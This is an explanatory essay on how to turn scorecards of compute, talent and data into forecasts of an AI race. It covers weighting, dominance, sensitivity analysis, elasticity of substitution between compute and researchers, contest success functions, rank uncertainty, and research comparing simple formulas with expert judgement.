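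Barron and Barrett found in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (1996) that centroid weights identified the best option more accurately than other formulas based on rankings. Danielson notes that centroid weights favour the top-ranked factor, which can misrepresent the views of someone who thinks the factors matter almost equally. Both points concern how well the weights match a decision-maker's own, so neither is evidence that an analyst has ranked compute, talent and data correctly for a forecast.

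### When the weights don't matter

Dominance fixes the order of B, C and D whatever positive weights the analyst chooses, but it becomes rarer as the number of factors grows. In *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice*, Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth (2005) derived a formula for how often one option at least matches all the others on every factor, assuming independent yes-or-no factors. If each factor is as likely to be present as absent, the formula gives 55% for four options and three factors. With ten factors, it falls to about 1%.

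Baucells and colleagues argue that a weaker condition, cumulative dominance, is much more common. It applies when the analyst knows the order of the weights but not their sizes. The analyst lists the factors from most to least important and keeps a running total of each rival's scores. If one rival's running total is never lower than the other's, that rival wins under every set of weights in that order.

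Suppose the order is data, compute, talent, and first place earns 3 points, second 2, third 1 and fourth none. The running totals are 3, 5, 7 for B and 0, 3, 6 for A, so B is ahead by 3, 2 and 1. B's lead in the weighted total is

3 × (w₁ − w₂) + 2 × (w₂ − w₃) + 1 × w₃

where w₁ is the largest weight and w₃ the smallest. None of these terms can be negative, so B must win. That is why A has no winning weightings in the first row of the table. If compute comes first, A leads at the start and B leads at the end, and the sizes of the weights matter again.

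Rescaling the scores in the table can remove the guarantee. If the analyst divides each figure by the best one, A's fivefold lead in compute puts it ahead after two factors even when data comes first. The guarantee also holds only if a weighted sum is the right way to combine the factors, a condition that *Cumulative dominance in multi-attribute choice* examines. Neither kind of dominance accounts for a factor that the analyst left out, so C could still win if it had a better algorithm.

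### Stated weights and actual influence

Even when an analyst publishes the weights, they may not show which factors drive the ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure a factor's influence by its "main effect", a statistic that Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

main effect = variance of the average total at each value of the factor ÷ variance of the total

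This measure shows how much the spread of the totals would shrink, on average, if everyone had the same value for the factor. When the factor and the total are linearly related, it equals the square of their correlation.

They give the example of a university dean who averages professors' scores for publications, teaching and administration, intending the three to count equally. If the scores are uncorrelated but publication scores have seven times the variance of the others, the main effect of publications is 0.78 and that of each of the others is 0.016. The dean can fix this by standardising the scores to have the same variance. But if teaching and administration then have a correlation of 0.7, their main effects are 0.66 each and that of publications is only 0.23. A professor could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as research, although the formula weights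 them equally.

Paruolo and colleagues found similar gaps in published indices. The 2009 Human Development Index, the United Nations' measure of living conditions, gave income and life expectancy a weight of 33% each, adult literacy 22% and school enrolment 11%. The main effects of all four were between 0.78 and 0.84, because the indicators were so closely correlated that each produced roughly the same ranking of countries. They call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". In the 2008 university ranking by the Times Higher Education Supplement, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but accounted for only about 9% of the total influence.

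They also calculated the weights that would give each indicator its intended influence. For four of the five indices they tested this way, at least one weight would have to be negative, so a university or country would lose points for doing better on that indicator. Most builders would not accept negative weights, so they could not give the indicators the influence they intended.

In the four-rival table, the weights are equal, but the squared correlation with the rank sum is 0.77 for compute, 0.77 for talent and only 0.09 for data. Data still decides the winner, because without it A would beat B with a rank sum of 2 to B's 4. Data has a small main effect because it does little to separate the field as a whole, even though it separates A from B by a lot. A forecaster should therefore also check which factors separate the leaders.

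### Counting one thing twice

Correlated columns can also change the winner when the analyst weights every column equally. Suppose the analyst splits compute into chips and data centres, and both new columns rank the rivals in the same order as compute did. A and B now tie at 7. If the analyst then splits talent into researchers and engineers, again with the same order, A leads 8 to 9. The splits add no information about the rivals, but they cut data's weight from 1/3 to 1/5.

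If two indicators measure the same thing, that thing gets the combined weight of both, which the OECD handbook calls double counting. Index builders often respond by dropping one indicator or giving both less weight, but the handbook cautions against relying on correlation alone. In an index of how ready businesses were for the internet, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. The builders still had to decide whether these measured the same thing or two different aspects of adopting technology.

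A forecaster needs to know whether each of two factors adds to the chance of winning when the other stays the same. Past contests can show this if they include cases where one factor was high and the other low. If chips and data centres have always gone together, past contests can't show which one affected the result.

### Testing how much the ranking moves

The OECD handbook uses the Technology Achievement Index, which scores countries on eight indicators such as patents, schooling and internet use, to show how much the choice of weights matters. The handbook compares five ways of setting the weights for 23 countries. Finland comes first under all five, but Norway comes 12th with equal weights, 16th with weights from the Analytic Hierarchy Process, and fifth under "benefit of the doubt", which gives each country the weights that suit it best. South Korea ranges from second to sixth.

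Weights are only one of the choices that an index builder makes, so the handbook recommends varying all of them together:

1. List the choices that could reasonably have gone another way. For the technology index, these included three ways of scaling the data, three weighting methods, three ways of combining the scores, the choice among 20 experts, and whether to drop an indicator.
2. Pick one option for each choice at random and calculate the ranking.
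3. Repeat this many times and record the range of places that each country gets. This is uncertainty analysis.
4. Work out how much of the variation in a country's place comes from each choice. This is sensitivity analysis, and it uses the same main-effect formula as Paruolo and colleagues, applied to the builder's choices instead of the indicators.

If a country stays first in nearly every run, its lead doesn't depend on the builder's choices. But every run uses the same list of candidate factors, so the test can't show that an important one is missing. According to the handbook, robustness is not enough, and a sound theory of what the index measures is more important.

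A recent AI ranking includes a small test of this kind. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, an opinion piece with a published method, scores 24 economies on six layers:

- governance
- utilities
- connectivity
- AI and compute
- use of AI in production
- "operational sovereignty", meaning a country's control over its own systems

Each layer counts for a sixth of the total score. China comes first with 96.0 points, and the United States comes tenth with 88.7. The United States rose to third when the index's makers gave more weight to AI and compute, and fell to 11th when they gave more weight to physical infrastructure.

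Places change easily because the scores are close together. Only 4.1 points separate Finland in fifth place from the United Arab Emirates in 14th, and the makers advise readers to treat France, the United States and Norway as a cluster. But the makers also chose equal weights for a reason, which was to measure how well a country can turn AI into economic production. They say that the United States is still winning "the conventional AI race", so third place and tenth place measure different things.

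The makers also removed two kinds of double counting. An earlier edition ranked the European Union alongside some of its own members, so the same infrastructure appeared twice. The new edition leaves the EU out of the ranking. It also counts data centres and AI models under "AI and compute", and counts them again under "production" only if there is separate evidence that industry is using them.

Some weights are less visible than the six equal shares. For example, the makers score industrial robots on a mix of density, total number and new installations. South Korea has 1,220 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers and China has 166, but China has about two million robots and installed 54% of the world's new ones in 2024. The mix therefore affects which country looks stronger, and changing the six main weights would not test that effect.

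### Changing the weights after a surprise

Suppose the contest ends and A wins. The analyst who predicted B can cut data's weight from 1/3 to 1/5, and the scorecard now gives the right answer. But the result doesn't show that 1/5 is the correct weight, since any weight below 1/4 would also have worked. The weights may not have been the problem at all. The ranks may not have shown how large A's lead in compute was, the table may have left out an important factor, or B may have had a 60% chance of winning and happened to lose.

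Overfitting means adjusting a rule to match past results so closely that it fits accidents as well as real patterns. According to the OECD handbook, a builder can choose weights to maximise the correlation between an index and some outside measure. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence if the builder chose the weights after seeing the measure.

A few past contests are a weak test of weights chosen to fit them. If two rivals meet in a series of contests and are ranked on three factors that have nothing to do with who wins, each factor is as likely to favour the loser as the winner in each contest. An analyst who fixed the weights in advance would have a one in eight chance of picking the first three winners. An analyst who chose the weights afterwards would have a one in two chance of finding positive weights that pick all three. For six contests, the chances are 1.6% for weights fixed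 in advance and about 14% for weights chosen afterwards.

With three factors, the possible weightings form a triangle. For each contest, at most one line divides the triangle, and a different rival wins on each side. Three contests divide it into four regions on average, and each region predicts a different set of winners. Eight sets of winners are possible, so on average half of them match some weighting. If the analyst also allows negative weights, some weighting will fit any three contests, apart from rare coincidences.

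Real analysts have more freedom than this, because they can also change the factors and the scaling. Some indices, such as the Belfer Center's technology index, let readers adjust the weights. This is a good way to see how much a ranking depends on its weights, but a reader who adjusts them until the ranking matches the latest result has found only one of the many weightings that fit. To learn whether the new weights are better, the analyst has to test them on contests that weren't used to choose them.

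## How do unequal inputs turn into a chance of winning?

In a weighted sum, factors replace one another at fixed rates. If one point of data can replace one point of compute, it can do so however much compute a developer has, so a developer with no chips could catch up by collecting enough text. That is implausible, so a forecaster has to estimate how easily the inputs actually replace one another, and then how much a lead in the combined result improves the chance of winning.

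### From inputs to strength

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that gives the output from the amounts of each input. A common one has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

strength = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + a₃x₃^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The x's are the amounts of compute, talent and data, the a's are shares that add up to 1, and ρ sets how easily the inputs replace one another. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution instead, which is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If one input becomes 1% dearer relative to another, a producer who wants to keep costs down uses σ% less of it relative to the other. Three values serve as reference cases:

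- When σ is infinite (ρ = 1), the inputs are perfect substitutes and the formula is a weighted sum.
- When σ is 1 (ρ approaches 0), the inputs multiply, each raised to the power of its share.
- When σ is 0 (ρ approaches minus infinity), the scarcest input sets the output, as wheels do for a carmaker with many engines and few tyres.

In the four-rival example, B has 0.2 times A's compute, 0.96 times its researchers and 1.1 times its data. With equal shares, and A's strength set at 1, B comes out as follows:

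| How the inputs combine | B's strength | If B doubles its researchers | If B doubles its compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 0.75 | 1.07 | 0.82 |
| They multiply | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The scarcest binds | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A leads in every case. The rank sum put B ahead only because it left out the size of the gaps. Strength is also steadier than a count of pairwise wins. If B hires 30 more researchers, B takes the lead in pairwise wins, but its strength rises only from 0.60 to 0.61 if the inputs multiply.

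The last two columns matter to anyone forecasting what B will do next. B can overtake A by hiring 480 people if the inputs are perfect substitutes, but those hires add nothing if the scarcest input is the limiting factor.

These figures assume A's mix is balanced, meaning that 1% more of any input would help A equally or, in the scarcest-binds case, that A has nothing to spare. In the scarcest-binds case, B would come out ahead only if even its 20 units of compute and 480 researchers were more than could be used with A's 100 units of data. Data alone would then decide the contest, and B would lead by 10%. An analyst could argue that AI development works like this, but would need evidence about data, which B's first place in the data column doesn't provide.

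### Weak links

The economist Michael Kremer published a well-known model of weak links in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In Kremer's model, making a product takes several tasks, and a mistake in any of them spoils the whole. If worker *i* does a task properly with probability qᵢ, the expected output is proportional to

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

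Small differences in quality compound across tasks. If a team must get ten tasks right to succeed, one that gets each task right 99% of the time succeeds about 90% of the time, while one at 95% per task succeeds only about 60% of the time. Adding staff doesn't fix this, because two careless workers on a task can't replace one careful worker.

The model also predicts that good workers end up together. If two workers with a q of 0.9 and two with a q of 0.5 are put in teams of two, teams of equals produce 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, while mixed teams produce 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. A 0.9 worker is therefore worth most to the firm that already employs the other 0.9 worker. A talent ranking based on headcount doesn't account for this concentration. *The Weakest Link*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives a possible example. China had about 7 million software engineers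 in 2023 and the United States about 4 million, but ARI suggests that a concentration of elite researchers may explain why Western institutions keep producing the most consequential advances.

ARI argues mainly from what would happen if compute, energy, data or talent were missing entirely. Chips don't run without energy, a model can't learn without data, and nobody builds anything without talent, so ARI concludes that AI systems are "only as strong as their weakest input", which is the case where σ is 0. But the argument shows only that a country needs some of all four, and that is true in every CES formula with σ of 1 or less, including the one where the inputs multiply. The United States and China both have a great deal of all four, so the argument doesn't show which of these formulas applies to them. ARI also advises the United States to try to lead on every input, which fits a strict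 weakest-link contest poorly, since a lead on an input that isn't scarce would be wasted.

Finding the weakest link depends on measuring the right quantity. ARI estimates that data centres in 2024 used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours of electricity in the United States and about 140 in China, but China's total electricity use is about twice that of the United States. China's larger total matters only so far as it can route the power to AI data centres before the contest ends.

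### Can researchers replace compute?

The most direct evidence on σ in AI comes from the debate over whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips. If research requires researchers and compute in fixed proportions, extra AI researchers would soon lack the compute to run experiments. In that case, B's 480 researchers also couldn't make up for its shortage of compute.

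Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of four AI labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each lab picks the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wants to do, which gives

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

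If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and labs respond by using 2% more compute per person, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2. One estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its biggest training runs. They did this because labs may need bigger experiments as they train bigger models, since a trick that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make frontier experiments and researchers perfect complements.

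Both results come from the same spending data. Labs spent a shrinking share of their research budgets on staff and a growing share on compute. Over the same years, the price of a calculation fell sharply relative to wages, so if labs were buying calculations, they were switching to the input that was getting cheaper. But training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If labs were buying experiments, they were spending more on the input that was getting more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

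Whitfill and Wu reran both versions with changes to the sample and the method:

| Version | σ, counting compute | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

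They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which overstates the similarity in the compute column. With different compute prices, σ is 0.89, on the complements side of 1, though the margin of error includes 1.

The data are also limited. The headcounts include sales and office staff. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. They note that this assumes the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate based on experiments "could be badly wrong". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different split, in which final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments used the rest. A wrong ratio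 doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

Neither version is clearly right. The one that counts compute has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed σ. Instead, σ fell sharply.

For B, the difference is enormous. Leave data aside, give compute and talent equal shares, and ask how many researchers B would need to match A while keeping its 20 units of compute:

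| Elasticity of substitution | Researchers B needs (A has 500) |
|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 900 |
| 2.58 | about 1,100 |
| 1 | 2,500 |
| 0.83 | about 5,400 |
| 0.70 or less | no number is enough |

The cut-off exists because extra labour can raise research strength only so far when σ is below 1. With equal shares and fixed compute, unlimited researchers can multiply research strength by at most 2^(1/|ρ|), which is 2 when σ is 0.5, 4 when it is 0.67 and 32 when it is 0.83. B needs a factor of 5 to make up for its compute, so hiring could be enough only in the last of these cases. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds a ceiling of about 30 times today's pace of progress for σ of 0.83. Compute and labour can therefore be complements whether hiring is nearly useless or keeps helping for a long time.

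Later work has not narrowed the range. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds the evidence mixed, and concludes that the answer depends mainly on whether experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, which is still unclear. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that the tasks within AI research are complements, but leaves the bottleneck from experiments to future work.

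We could learn more from an experiment than from another regression. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomised compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising both staff and compute. As a cheap alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either input alone adds little progress but doubling both adds a lot, the inputs are complements.

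Labs also use compute to train their models, not only to run experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster at large scale (about 2.5 times a year) than at small scale (about 1.5 times). If so, a rival with good researchers but few chips gets less out of the same ideas. Labs increasingly use compute as labour too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Whitfill and Wu could ignore this use of compute because they assumed that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025. Compute and talent are harder to score separately in 2026, because a rival short of compute can also run fewer AI systems to do research.

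Some knowledge spreads to rivals who didn't develop it, which helps B. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas from leading labs can reach labs with less compute through gossip, researchers who change jobs, and attempts to reconstruct a method from public information. Learning that something is possible can also prompt others to try it. A production function that uses only B's own inputs will then underestimate B's output.

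### From strength to a probability

Even an exact strength ratio is not yet a forecast. Economists turn one into a probability with a contest success function. The version that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, to study lobbying, gives A's chance against B as

P(A wins) = S_A^m ÷ (S_A^m + S_B^m)

where S is strength and m is the decisiveness exponent, which sets how reliably the stronger side wins. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, explain that the effort in such a formula can itself be the output of a production function with many inputs. Rai and Sarin (2007), in *Generalized Contest Success Functions*, worked out the theory for contestants who make several kinds of investment. So an analyst can combine compute, talent and data into strength first and then compare strengths.

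If the inputs multiply, A is 1.68 times as strong as B. A's chance of winning is 53% when m is 0.2, 63% when m is 1 and 93% when m is 5. As m approaches zero, each side's chance approaches 50%, regardless of strength. As m approaches infinity, the stronger side's chance approaches 100%. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) notes that Frederick Lanchester's classic equations of military combat correspond to the infinite limit. An analyst who names the top scorer as the winner also assumes that the stronger side always wins.

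An exponent of 1 has a natural interpretation in research. If each rival runs independent trials, each trial is equally likely to produce the best idea, and the best idea wins, then A's chance of winning is its share of all the trials. Jia and colleagues cite a proof by Baye and Hoppe that this kind of innovation contest is equivalent to Tullock's formula with m equal to 1. The proof depends on the trials being independent, so a lab that learns from its earlier trials could do better than its share.

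Uncertainty about σ and uncertainty about m multiply the possibilities. These are A's chances of beating B, from the same inputs:

| How the inputs combine | m = 0.2 | m = 1 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 51% | 57% | 80% |
| They multiply | 53% | 63% | 93% |
| The scarcest binds | 58% | 83% | more than 99.9% |

A is the favourite everywhere in the table, but its chance of winning ranges from about even to nearly certain. An analyst who doesn't know m should average the forecasts over its possible values instead of picking one. If the inputs multiply and the three exponents are equally plausible, A's chance is 69%.

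Hirshleifer proposed a different formula, in which the gap between the two sides matters instead of the ratio:

P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(S_B − S_A)))

Here k plays the role of m. The two formulas differ most in the chance they give a weak rival. Under Tullock's ratio formula, a side that commits nothing is certain to lose to a side that commits anything. In one of Hirshleifer's examples of the difference formula, a side that commits nothing against about 66 units still has a 6.7% chance of winning. Hirshleifer thought that the ratio formula suits battles under close to ideal conditions, with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness, while the difference formula suits contests with places to hide, poor information and a winner who gets tired or distracted. AI development seems closer to the second description, since labs keep secrets and can be slow to follow up their own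 discoveries.

The formulas also need different kinds of numbers. Tullock's result doesn't change if the analyst measures strength in different units, but it does change if the same amount is added to every score, so it needs a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Hirshleifer's result doesn't change when the same amount is added to every score. Xu's scores, 29 points for the United States and 25 for China, have no obvious zero. Dividing 29 by the total of 54 gives the United States a 54% chance of winning, which is Tullock's formula with m arbitrarily set to 1. Hirshleifer's formula gives 52% if k is 0.02 and 88% if k is 0.5.

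Estimating m or k from past contests is hard even in sport, where there are plenty of them. Jia and colleagues list several obstacles. Researchers can't observe effort, so they use stand-ins such as troop numbers or money, and leave out morale, intelligence and logistics, which they can't quantify. Results also affect effort. When Jia estimated contest functions from professional basketball, he dropped games in which one team led by 20 or more points after three quarters, because coaches then rest their best players. He also dropped games after 31 March, when some teams have little left to play for. Even with good data, the competing formulas fit about equally well, and one survey concluded that telling two of them apart would take an unrealistic amount of data. The AI race has no finished contests to estimate from, so its m is a judgement.

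### When the favourite will probably lose

With more than two rivals, each one's chance of winning is its S^m divided by the sum of S^m for all the rivals. If the inputs multiply, the strengths (S) in the example are 1 for A, 0.60 for B, 0.46 for C and 0.27 for D. With m at 1, their chances are 43%, 26%, 20% and 12%, so A is clearly the favourite but will probably lose. A's chance would be only 28% if m were 0.2, and 91% if m were 5.

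"A is the most likely winner" and "A will probably win" are different claims, and a ranking can't show which one the analyst means.

In these formulas, the odds between A and B don't depend on who else competes, and stay at 1.68 to 1 when m is 1. The rank sum violates this property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but Jia and colleagues report that many real contests violate it too. If a newcomer copied B's approach, it would probably take a larger share of B's chance of winning than of A's, whereas the formulas would reduce both by the same proportion.

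A scorecard also gives no chance of winning to anyone it leaves out. A perfect scorecard of AI labs from 2014 would have included only one of Whitfill and Wu's four leading labs, DeepMind. OpenAI was founded at the end of 2015, Anthropic in 2021 and DeepSeek in 2023.

An analyst can make room for newcomers by adding a constant to the bottom of the formula:

P(A wins) = S_A^m ÷ (s + S_A^m + S_B^m + S_C^m + S_D^m)

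Jia and colleagues describe a constant like *s* as a way to allow for a draw, in which nobody wins the prize, but it can also represent rivals who aren't on the list. If the unlisted rivals together are as strong as B, A's chance falls from 43% to 34%. The best way to estimate *s* is to check how often the winners of similar contests were missing from lists made at the start. The longer the forecast, the larger *s* should be, since newcomers have more time to appear.

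### How firm is a rank?

The example has so far treated every figure as exact, but real figures have errors. Ranks can exaggerate these errors, because a small one may move a rival several places. In 1996, the statisticians Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter examined league tables of schools and hospitals and urged anyone who ranks institutions to show the uncertainty in the ranks.

Magne Mogstad, Joseph Romano, Azeem Shaikh and Daniel Wilhelm published a general method for doing this in 2024. *csranks* (2024), a free software package for statisticians, computes such ranges, and its example ranks countries by their students' results in the PISA school tests. In outline, the method has three steps:

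1. Compare every pair of rivals, and note which differences are too large to be chance, allowing for the number of comparisons.
2. A rival's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of rivals who are clearly better.
3. Its worst possible rank is the total number of rivals minus the number who are clearly worse.

Suppose every figure in the four-rival table has a standard error of 5%. The compute ranks are reliable, because the gaps between neighbours are at least four standard errors wide. On talent, A and B could easily swap places, since they differ by only 20 researchers and the error on that difference is about 35. On data, each of the four rivals could be anywhere from first to fourth, because even the widest gap, the 10 units between A and B, is only about 1.3 standard errors.

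A's rank sum could therefore be from 3 to 7, and B's from 4 to 8. A's fourth place on data, which lost it the lead, is one of the least certain ranks in the table. The strength calculation is much less sensitive to the same errors. If the inputs multiply, B's strength is 0.60 of A's with a standard error of about 4%, so it would very probably stay between 0.55 and 0.65.

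## Do simple scores beat expert judgement?

Calculating a probability from inputs requires an elasticity of substitution and a decisiveness exponent, and nobody has good estimates of either for AI. Forecasters without such estimates usually rely on expert opinion. Researchers have compared experts with simple formulas, such as adding up scores, for about a century, and the formulas have seldom done worse.

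### Formulas against clinicians

One of the earliest of these formulas was a scorecard from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which released prisoners would offend again. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the method. Burgess chose 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and work history, scored each man 0 or 1 on each factor, and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

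Burgess also compared the scorecard's forecasts with those of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists called a man a good risk, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 86% for the scorecard. When they called a man a bad risk, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 51% for the scorecard. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", whereas the scorecard classified every man.

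The psychologist Paul Meehl collected comparisons of formulas and expert judgement in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. About 20 existed by then, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Meehl considered only problems with a few possible outcomes, where the expert and the formula worked from the same data. He concluded that formulas would do at least as well as experts on these problems, but he thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions.

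Recht argues that Meehl's result is close to true by definition. If a forecaster's score is an average over many people, the best prediction for people with the same data depends only on how often the outcome happens among them. So a rule based on counting past cases is hard to beat if the future resembles the past.

Larger reviews have supported Meehl. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 63 studies and experts in eight. The other 65 were close to ties, so in about half the studies the formula's main advantage was its lower cost. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found a similar, modest advantage for formulas. Recht reports that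 in the project's strictest sample of 48 comparisons, 52% favoured formulas and 10% favoured clinicians.

The advantage is bigger in hiring. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, combined 25 samples from 17 studies. They measured accuracy by the correlation between the prediction and the later result, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one:

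| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| College grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

In many of these studies, the experts had more information about the applicants than the formulas used. When Kuncel and colleagues made the strictest allowance for overfitting, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes but never reversed.

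Neither the experts nor the formulas predict well in absolute terms. If predictions and results follow bell curves, a predictor whose correlation with results is r picks the better of two randomly chosen candidates with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. For job performance, that is 59% for the experts (r = 0.28) and 64.5% for the formulas (r = 0.44), so even the formulas would be wrong about a third of the time.

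The modern version of Meehl's question is whether people do better with an AI system's help. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. According to MIT Sloan, people working with AI can gain when they are better at the task than the AI is.

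### Equal weights and random weights

Many of these formulas used weights estimated from past results, which the author of an AI scorecard doesn't have. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that lacking such weights often doesn't matter. Dawes called a formula "improper" if its weights were not chosen to fit the outcome. The weights might be equal, based on intuition, or random.

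Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had tested the idea in 1974 on five earlier studies. They standardised each factor, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. They then set the direction of each factor in advance, so that a higher score always pointed to a better result, and drew the weights at random. They did this 10,000 times for each study. They also tried unit weighting, which gives every standardised factor the same weight. These are the correlations between each prediction and the true result:

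| What was predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
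| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

Random weights matched or beat the average judge in every study, and equal weights did better than random ones. Equal weights also beat regression on new cases in three of the four studies that allow the comparison. The exception was the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 factors, or about 78 patients per factor. The studies of grades had 90 students and ten factors, or nine students per factor. Dawes reports a rule of thumb that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per factor before its weights beat equal ones.

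The two studies of grades used the same students, so they are hardly independent. The judges' correlation of 0.19 with faculty ratings comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because the admissions committee had changed its rating scale.

The ellipse experiment is the most relevant to AI scorecards. The experimenters gave each ellipse a value based on its size, eccentricity and greyness, using the formula *ij* + *jk* + *ik*. Although this formula multiplies the factors in pairs, a plain sum of the factors had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. Adding can track a multiplicative rule quite well if doing better on any factor always helps. But the 0.97 is for the whole set of ellipses, many of which must have been easy to tell apart, so it doesn't show that the sum would find the single best one.

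Dawes thought experts do badly because people are good at choosing factors and judging their direction, but bad at combining them. As evidence, a formula fitted to an expert's own past judgements usually predicts better than the expert does. The formula copies the expert's policy and applies it the same way every time. In the Illinois study, the judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the outcomes, compared with 0.50 for the formulas that imitated them.

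Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested how much of the problem is inconsistency. They used records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with a randomly weighted sum of the seven, either keeping the same random weights for every candidate or drawing new ones for each. They repeated each version 10,000 times and compared the results with supervisors' later ratings of performance:

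| Method | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same random weights for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Simple sum | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best weights in hindsight | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

At company B, the psychologists did about as well as weights chosen at random for each candidate, and all 10,000 sets of fixed random weights beat them in both samples. At company A, fixed random weights beat them 77% of the time. Every formula still depended on the psychologists' ratings on the seven dimensions.

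Commentary about AI can have a similar problem to the psychologists'. An analyst who stresses talent when discussing the United States and energy when discussing China is weighting the factors differently for each country. A scorecard may have other flaws, but it prevents this by applying the same weights to both.

### Why the weights matter so little

Samuel Wilks pointed out in 1938 that different weighted sums of the same factors tend to give similar results. Dawes gives the example of two uncorrelated factors, X and Y. The sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though each emphasizes a different factor. Decision researchers call this a flat maximum, meaning that moving away from the best weights reduces accuracy only slightly.

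Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth worked out in 1975 when equal weights should predict better than regression weights. Regression weights tend to overfit small samples, while equal weights don't depend on the sample, so they can't overfit it or give a factor the wrong sign by chance. Howard Wainer made a similar case in 1976 in a paper subtitled *It Don't Make No Nevermind*.

Suppose three factors have correlations of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 with the result, and 0.3 with one another. The best weights, in the ratio 3.7 to 2.3 to 1, give a sum that has a correlation of 0.57 with the result. Equal weights give a correlation of 0.55. An analyst would need many past cases to estimate the weights well enough to gain that 0.02.

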